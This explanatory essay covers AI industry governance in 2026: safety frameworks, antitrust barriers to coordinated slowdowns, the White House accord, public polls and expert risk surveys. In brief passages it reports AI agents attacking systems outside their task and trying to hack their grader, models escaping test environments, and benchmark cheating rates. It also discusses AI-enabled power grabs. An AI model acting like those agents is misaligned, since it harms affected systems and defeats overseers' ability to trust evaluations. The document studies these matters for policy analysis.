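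Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about whether a careful company does more good by staying near the front. Anthropic's case depends on its rivals being less careful than it is, and on its research and influence outweighing the harm from the extra competition it creates. The critics can reply that Anthropic is one of the rivals that other companies cite when they refuse to slow down. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and was still near the top of the rankings in November, which is some evidence that a company can pause alone. But Anthropic had originally promised a pause of indefinite length, which could hurt a company far more.

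### How much harm the benefits are worth

In October 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's agency. He was explaining how OpenAI's view of strict guardrails differed from Anthropic's. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and that most people would reject the trade if they had a say.

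Taken generally, the remark isn't unusual. Societies accept road deaths for the benefits of driving, and Anthropic also weighs benefits against risks in its reports. An AI model that refused every question about chemistry would be safer in one respect but useless to a chemistry student. But Altman didn't say how many bad things, how bad, or who should bear them. A small chance of a pandemic is a very different risk from a few more scams, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

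### Different companies, different behaviour

Altman's remark might lead one to expect OpenAI's models to behave worse than Anthropic's. In one set of tests they behaved better. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios, and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). A report on the Chinese financial site East Money gives these rates:

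| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Competition hasn't pushed every company down to the same standard, at least on cheating. Customers have their own reasons to want an agent that does the work honestly, so safety and sales may align here, but they may not align on the risk that a stranger uses a model to make a weapon. The two Google models differ far more from each other than the three best models do, so a company's framework for catastrophic risks evidently doesn't determine how a particular model behaves in everyday work.

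Microsoft has proposed a stricter rule for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Meta also promises to publish a description of how its models should behave, which includes accepting shutdown.

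### What the law leaves to the companies

Companies say little about some of the most serious risks unless they are required to. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Almost none acknowledged the risk that companies would race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, or that power would become concentrated among those who control it. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged that AI might pursue the wrong goals. The sample excluded companies that weren't listed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it.

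US states have begun to require more disclosure from frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main laws. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, covers similar topics.

| Rule | In effect | Main requirements | Maximum level of risk |
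|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | None |
| EU code of practice | Already in use | Safety framework, risk assessments and reports | None; companies set their own criteria |

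California's figure of 50 deaths or $1 billion defines which risks a company must address, but it sets no maximum probability for such a disaster. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer instead describes its own method and then decides whether risks, in OpenAI's words, "remain within acceptable levels".

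These rules still constrain companies. A published framework gives employees, journalists and regulators something to compare with a company's conduct, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. But that fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and an auditor can do little with a standard as vague as "acceptable". Disclosure rules can even discourage firm promises, because each one is a commitment the company might break. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents separate from the voluntary frameworks that describe their own approach.

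### Agreement, imitation or competition

The frameworks look alike partly because companies openly copied one another. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's choice of which dangers to track. Google DeepMind, the third frontier developer to publish a framework, cites both Anthropic's and OpenAI's. DiMaggio and Powell expected this kind of imitation where success is hard to measure.

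The law has since become another reason companies' frameworks resemble each other. GovAI observes that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, and companies now write new frameworks to satisfy those rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU code. Two companies that used it could produce very similar documents without communicating.

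Competition is the best explanation for the clauses about rivals. Each company gains by keeping the freedom to respond to a less careful competitor, whatever the others write in their frameworks. A secret agreement to be careful would probably have produced firmer promises, since those are the ones a company is tempted to break. A secret agreement to be careless would fit the clauses better, but the companies wouldn't need one. Their thresholds and their models' behavior also differ, which is evidence against a common standard.

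Tacit coordination is harder to rule out. A company that publishes how it will respond to its rivals gives them some of the information they would need to coordinate without talking. Anthropic's offer to match careful competitors is close to an open invitation to do so. But the offer works only if Anthropic can tell how careful they are, and Anthropic expects that it often can't. The frameworks contain no promise by one developer to another. The places to look for one are the White House accord that the companies signed in September 2026 and the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

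## What happened in 2026 when developers coordinated openly

Frontier developers were cooperating on safety long before any of them proposed to slow down together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That year OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead points out that both companies had already released those models, so the results came too late to affect the release.

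None of this required a company to give up a lead, since a company can warn a rival about a security flaw and keep training at full speed. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies began to discuss measures that would require them to give up more.

### A testing body and a slower pace

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation to test leading AI models before companies release them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the organisation's funding, because testing would require expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

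Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly for two reasons. First, progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

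The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei wanted to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability, but did not want to halt training. Amodei conceded that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

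Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis backed the call for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called such warnings irresponsible, and President Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

### What competition law allows

A developer can legally slow down on its own, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But if rivals promise one another to stop, a court may treat the promise as a restriction of output.

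Felstead examines four versions of a joint pause from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop similar work, and they all resume once they have adequate precautions. The versions differ in what makes the other developers stop.

| Version | Why the others stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
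| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with one another | High, as a restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each has signed a contract with the same auditor | Considerable, though a court might weigh the benefits |
| Pausing requirement | The law obliges them to | None |

With a mutual auditor, company B might have to stop work because company A's model failed, even if B's model had passed. That looks much like an agreement between A and B. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help persuade a court to apply the "rule of reason", under which judges weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Courts have applied this rule where a product could not exist unless rivals cooperated, as when football teams agree on the rules of the game.

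AI developers would struggle to use that argument, since they already sell models without a joint pause. They would also face the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe construction. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and the case for a joint slowdown comes close to that argument.

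Shared tests and incident reports are legally much safer, and Felstead expects courts to uphold most of them. The companies would still have to be careful about what else they learned. If they exchanged release dates or planned prices, they could compete less without ever agreeing to. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model may be able to guess when it will go on sale. Two companies also could not legally agree on a minimum price to pay for safety research, even if they were sincere.

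Congress has sometimes created safe harbours, rules that protect certain kinds of cooperation in advance. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research. It also limits the liability of companies that notify the government to the actual harm, instead of the usual three times that amount. Joint safety tests would probably qualify, but Felstead doubts that a pause would, because the act excludes restrictions on output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

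The precedent for sharing information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies warn each other about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models.

Officials can also reassure companies without a new law. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines presumed that cooperation was lawful if the partners together had no more than 20 percent of the market. Joint research also qualified if at least three other independent efforts could take its place. Felstead doubts that either rule would help frontier developers, who are few and large. A company can still ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a particular plan, but the answer wouldn't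 stop a customer from suing.

Austin recounts that the companies had for weeks been calling antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. They were right about a contract to slow down, but much less clearly right about tests and warnings, which they had been sharing since 2025.

### A standards authority without a government behind it

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. The details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before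 release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had specified what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead without it.

This makes the comparison with FINRA much weaker. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and it can expel them from the business. An AI developer that disliked the new authority's verdict could leave. A voluntary body can still publish test results that embarrass a careless member, but it can do little about a company that expects to gain more from rushing than it would lose in reputation.

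A body that tests every leading model before release would also know roughly when each company planned to release one. It would need strict rules about who could see that information, or companies could use it to coordinate in ways that antitrust law forbids.

### The White House accord

When AI companies talked of slowing down in September, President Trump threatened to use Washington's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against them. Then, on September 29, he invited them to the White House to sign an agreement on safety.

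Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump wants the government to use for AI. Besides Trump himself, they were Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company undertook to:

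- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outsider check it too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

Each company can keep its promises without help from the others. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The only joint commitment was to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

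The accord also put no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, took it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

Austin describes the clause about regular meetings as something like a soft antitrust waiver. It gives the companies informal federal approval to discuss standards, but a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a document. A customer or a state attorney general could still sue over an agreement reached in those talks. The administration could also change its mind and prosecute, and it can use that threat to discourage coordination it dislikes.

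### The FTC inquiry

The morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had attended the ceremony, revealed that his agency had opened an inquiry weeks earlier into several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to a task force that would manage the government's relations with the same companies.

This FTC inquiry was about consumers, although the agency also enforces competition law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) says the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

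Austin suspects that officials may be using the inquiry to threaten companies that want to slow down. One FTC official did say, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", which is an unusual goal for a consumer regulator. But the agency also had ordinary reasons to investigate, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. The timing and one remark are not enough to show that the inquiry was a punishment. A company's lawyers would still have to consider that possibility before advising the company to join a slowdown.

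### Separate steps after the accord

Anthropic soon began the first step of Amodei's plan. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

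The two companies needed no contract for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how he thinks such practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, those companies take more interest in the policy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It is the kind of imitation DiMaggio and Powell described. But the accord had also committed OpenAI to an outside evaluator, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was copying Anthropic and how much it was keeping its word to Trump.

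Inviting evaluators in does not slow a company down much. Amodei now looked to Congress for limits on speed. The November essay proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei still regarded stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Legislation would be Felstead's fourth version, the one that carries no antitrust risk.

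### The cryptography statement

OpenAI and Anthropic acted together again on December 5, this time over cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They had told the government about weaknesses they found. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026) reports that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

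In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

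The statement is stronger evidence of coordination than any similarity between the companies' safety frameworks, because two rivals described their response to the same danger in one document. But each company might have chosen its restrictions separately before they wrote it. The statement also did nothing to restrain other companies, since only two issued it.

### What the companies agreed and what they only planned

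| Step | Date | Status | Does it limit the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Operating | No |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement | March 2025 | Announced; few details public | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | 2025 | Done | No |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | September 2026 | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | OpenAI confirmed work on a standards body; the rest comes from unnamed people | Not among its reported tasks |
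| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Signed; not legally binding | No |
| Cryptography statement | December 5, 2026 | Published | No pause announced |

The companies had carried out or signed only measures that let each of them continue at the same pace, and the one step that would have slowed them all was still a proposal.

### Would an exemption help the public or the leaders?

The case for letting developers agree is that two companies in a race, which would otherwise both rush, can do better if each can rely on the other's promise not to. Embedded evaluators would make such a promise easier to check. Felstead adds that cooperation can reduce hostility between companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that hostility made disaster more likely.

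In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They do not object to safety talks themselves, and suggest how to structure them until Washington provides better leadership. Gomez, whose company competes with the leading developers, asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect.

A safety standard could protect the leading developers from competition. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million for each model. That would add 2 percent to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train, but it would double the cost of one that takes $20 million. A standard might also require developers to monitor how people use their models and to withdraw a model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Such a rule might be sensible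 for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would also remove the cheap competitors that, as Goldstein and Salib argue, keep the leaders' prices down.

Companies have misused private standards before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a vote on whether an electrical safety code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic. The proposal to allow it lost by four votes. The steel makers argued that plastic was a fire hazard. The Court held that they were not immune from an antitrust suit, because people with an economic interest in the outcome had decided it.

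That case doesn't show that the planned authority would behave the same way. Its founders had published no rules by the time of the September reports, so the fear of exclusion was a prediction. That prediction would become more convincing if small developers had no vote, the tests cost far more than they needed to, or cloud companies refused to host any model without a certificate. The last possibility deserves attention because Amazon and Google, two of the leading developers' biggest suppliers, own stakes in Anthropic.

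An argument can still be right when the person making it stands to benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei is calling for a slower race while leading it. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that leaves everyone in the same order. In a newsletter about the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

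Some of the critics therefore want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no rules are necessary but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to set the rules. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise wants rules from outside the industry that push the companies' decisions towards the public interest. A law requiring a pause would solve the companies' antitrust problem without an exemption, and it would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

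Congress might not pass such a law for years. In the meantime, a narrow exemption could cover warnings and tests, where the safety benefit is clearest and the danger to competition is smallest, and leave a joint slowdown to legislation. Existing law may already be good enough for that. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its contributors in November whether coordinating the release of new capabilities needed special protection. One of the two positions it offered was that no exemption is necessary, because the law can already recognise genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation.

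### What the request for permission reveals about the race

The companies could race without an agreement but thought they needed the government's help to stop. This fits a structural explanation well, and antitrust law is one of the structural causes. It adds to competitive pressure because it lets each company race alone but may punish companies for promising one another to slow down.

Most of the evidence for this comes from executives with a reason to say it, since "we can't slow down alone" excuses a company for going fast. Still, the request brought a threat of criminal prosecution from the president, which makes it more believable than an ordinary press release.

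But antitrust law can explain only part of the race. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. For years, then, he didn't want an agreement, so the law was not what kept him from seeking one. Companies also took some steps in 2026 that needed no permission. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, and in September Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". No company has tried a long pause, so it is still unknown how much further one could go alone before it lost its place in the race.

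Governments also influenced the pace, which a model of competing companies leaves out. Trump pressed the companies to go faster, while the National Security Agency reportedly asked two of them to stop one kind of research. Antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle to that pause, since a government agency had asked for it. The companies still announced no pause, so permission alone was not enough. They may have agreed with Goldwasser that stopping would do little good, or feared that others would carry on.

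The episode concerned only one of the four decisions, how much risk to accept. Nobody asked for an exemption to agree on which languages a model should handle or whose writing it should learn from. Each company could make those choices alone, so they needed no permission, and few people with power were asking the companies to choose differently.

The accord also makes it harder to tell coordination from coincidence. Before September 29, 2026, two companies with similar safety rules might have copied each other or obeyed the same law. Now that six companies have publicly committed to meet and set standards together, their similarities are weaker evidence of what each would have done alone. Researchers who want to know that will have to study developers outside the meetings, such as Cohere, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

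## What the public and experts say when asked

In September 2026, several AI executives called for slower development, and President Trump threatened them for it. Pollsters were asking the public about the same issue that month. The results help show whether frontier developers decide as other people would, at least on speed and danger, but pollsters rarely ask about training data or languages.

### How fast is too fast

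In a poll of 2,140 US adults, 64 percent thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC, conducted the interviews from September 24 to 28. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points.

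Other pollsters found similar majorities. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent "about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent weren't sure. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, and the two less worried answers drew 14 points more than in Pew's. Perhaps people who aren't sure mostly choose one of those two answers when a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an option. Opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

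Small changes in wording matter too. In a poll on May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, it asked a similar question, and the figures were 71 percent for Democrats, 66 percent for Republicans and 59 percent for independents, so the total must have been below 71 percent.

In that second poll, Republicans were only 5 points less likely than Democrats to think AI was advancing too quickly. Trump then dismissed the executives' warnings as "hoaxes." By late September, the gap in AP-NORC's poll was 22 points, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanting a slower pace. The two polls had different samples and wording, so they can't show that Trump changed anyone's mind, but people's views on speed may depend partly on who is asking for a slowdown.

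In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This doesn't necessarily mean they disapproved, since people can be surprised by the pace and still welcome it.

When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, about 8 in 10 chose careful development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei proposed.

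These answers don't show how long a developer should wait, because someone who wants one more month of testing and someone who wants a ten-year delay can both answer "too fast". The polls also don't show what people would accept in exchange for a slower pace, such as getting a medical treatment a year later.

People's use of AI products doesn't show that they approve of how fast AI is being developed, though a developer might argue that it does. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one in four Americans use AI chatbots every day, but also that more adults expected AI to affect them badly than well. People can use a chatbot because their colleagues do and still want slower development, just as drivers can support speed limits. Customers can choose between the models on sale, but that choice gives them no way to slow the race between developers.

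### Danger, and who should set the rules

Larger majorities support safety rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 73 percent combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned, as Our World in Data explains in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

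People can be very concerned about a danger they think is unlikely, as a parent may be about a 1 percent chance that a child has a serious illness. Two weeks before the Quinnipiac release, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll that asked about risk, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

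The 86 percent support for independent standards contrasts with current practice. Each developer's own executives judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are designing the planned standards authority themselves. But the word "independent" may appeal to people who disagree about who qualifies. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the most common answer was the technology industry, with 28 percent, followed by state governments with 26 percent, Congress with 24 and the president with 11. The three government answers add up to 61 percent, so a single "government" option might have been the most common answer by a wide margin.

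Many Americans also doubt the politicians who would write the rules. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. About 8 in 10 thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did about competing with China.

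### Anthropic's staff and the rest of the world

Developers' staff may differ from the public in their values or in their expectations. Anthropic measured expectations in August and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Among staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

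People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and once there they see models that the public can't. Either could explain the gap, but the gap doesn't show which group would take more risk, because someone who expects very powerful AI has more to hope for and more to fear. It does make polls on speed harder to interpret, since most Americans who want AI to slow down are probably imagining something much less powerful than what Anthropic's staff think they are building. If they shared the staff's forecast, they might want more caution, or they might be more impatient for the benefits.

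Americans are also a small minority of the people these decisions affect. A 32-country survey by the polling company Ipsos, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos conducts most of its international surveys online, so in countries where fewer people use the internet, its samples tend to be more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. People these samples are likely to miss, such as farmers without a reliable connection, might feel differently about AI.

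Even so, a slowdown that pleased most Americans could disappoint many people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections. Some of the people excited about AI live in regions whose languages the leading models handle worst, and they may still be unhappy with how developers divide their effort between languages such as English and Javanese.

### What 272 experts expected

Experts know more than the public about how AI works, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds help separate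 real disagreements from misunderstandings about definitions.

The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percent of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. One of the risks was "power centralization", which covers the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or can use powerful AI, and the unfair sharing of its benefits. It applies to governments as well as companies. These five risks had the highest average severity:

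| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing more is done (95% confidence interval) | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
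| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Power centralization ranked fourth, but only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order means little. As the last column shows, experts thought cost-effective measures by governments and organisations would cut the chance of a catastrophe from an AI race by more than half, but the chance of one from power centralization by only about two-fifths. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. The researchers didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

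"Catastrophe" also covers events as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and harms that are difficult to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. Alphabet's shareholders lost about $500 billion in a single day in October 2026, which few people would consider as bad as the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million or more deaths than to one million.

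The confidence intervals show how precisely the researchers know the panel's average, not how much individual experts differed, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the experts agreed. If half the experts had put the chance at zero and the other half at 36 percent, the average would still be 18 percent.

When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included power centralization. Only the risk of weapons and cyberattacks was chosen more often, by 26.8 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, 12.5 percent would have picked each risk. Saeri and colleagues call the result "dispersion rather than consensus".

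The panel agreed much more about who was vulnerable to the risks and who should address them. The researchers counted a consensus when 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By that standard, the experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization. For most risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and governments, and little to the public because it has little power to change things. They were therefore relying partly on frontier developers to address a risk that comes from those developers' own power.

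The experts weren't a random sample of people who study AI, and many of them co-wrote the study. Their percentages record what a group of informed people believed in late 2025. Nobody can yet check those beliefs against how often such catastrophes happen.

### Fewer than 25 people in control

The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) considers a more extreme outcome in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, putting the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The post appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very advanced AI.

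The 23 percent is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arriving this century and on researchers solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50 percent chance that both happen, the chance of reaching this outcome by this route is about 11.5 percent. Solving alignment in this sense would not rule out a seizure of power, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly will also obey an owner who wants to seize power.

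Would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, points out that soldiers can refuse an order and officials can delay carrying it out. Workers can also bargain because employers need their labour. If AI replaced the soldiers, officials and workers, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. A large lead in AI research would add to the danger, but the post argues that automation would shift power even if several rivals had equally good AI.

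Heads of government play a part in most of the 23 percent. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, a democracy's leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this smaller share is that a government can watch a company's power grow and step in.

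In 2026 the president, the FTC and the National Security Agency all pressured AI companies, which somewhat supports that reasoning, though the companies didn't always give in. But the 8 percent figure understates the companies' part in the danger, because it leaves out cases where a president needs a developer's help to seize power.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an earlier report by Forethought, likewise names heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as most likely to use AI to stage a coup, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, and that developers check their models for secret loyalties to one person or group.

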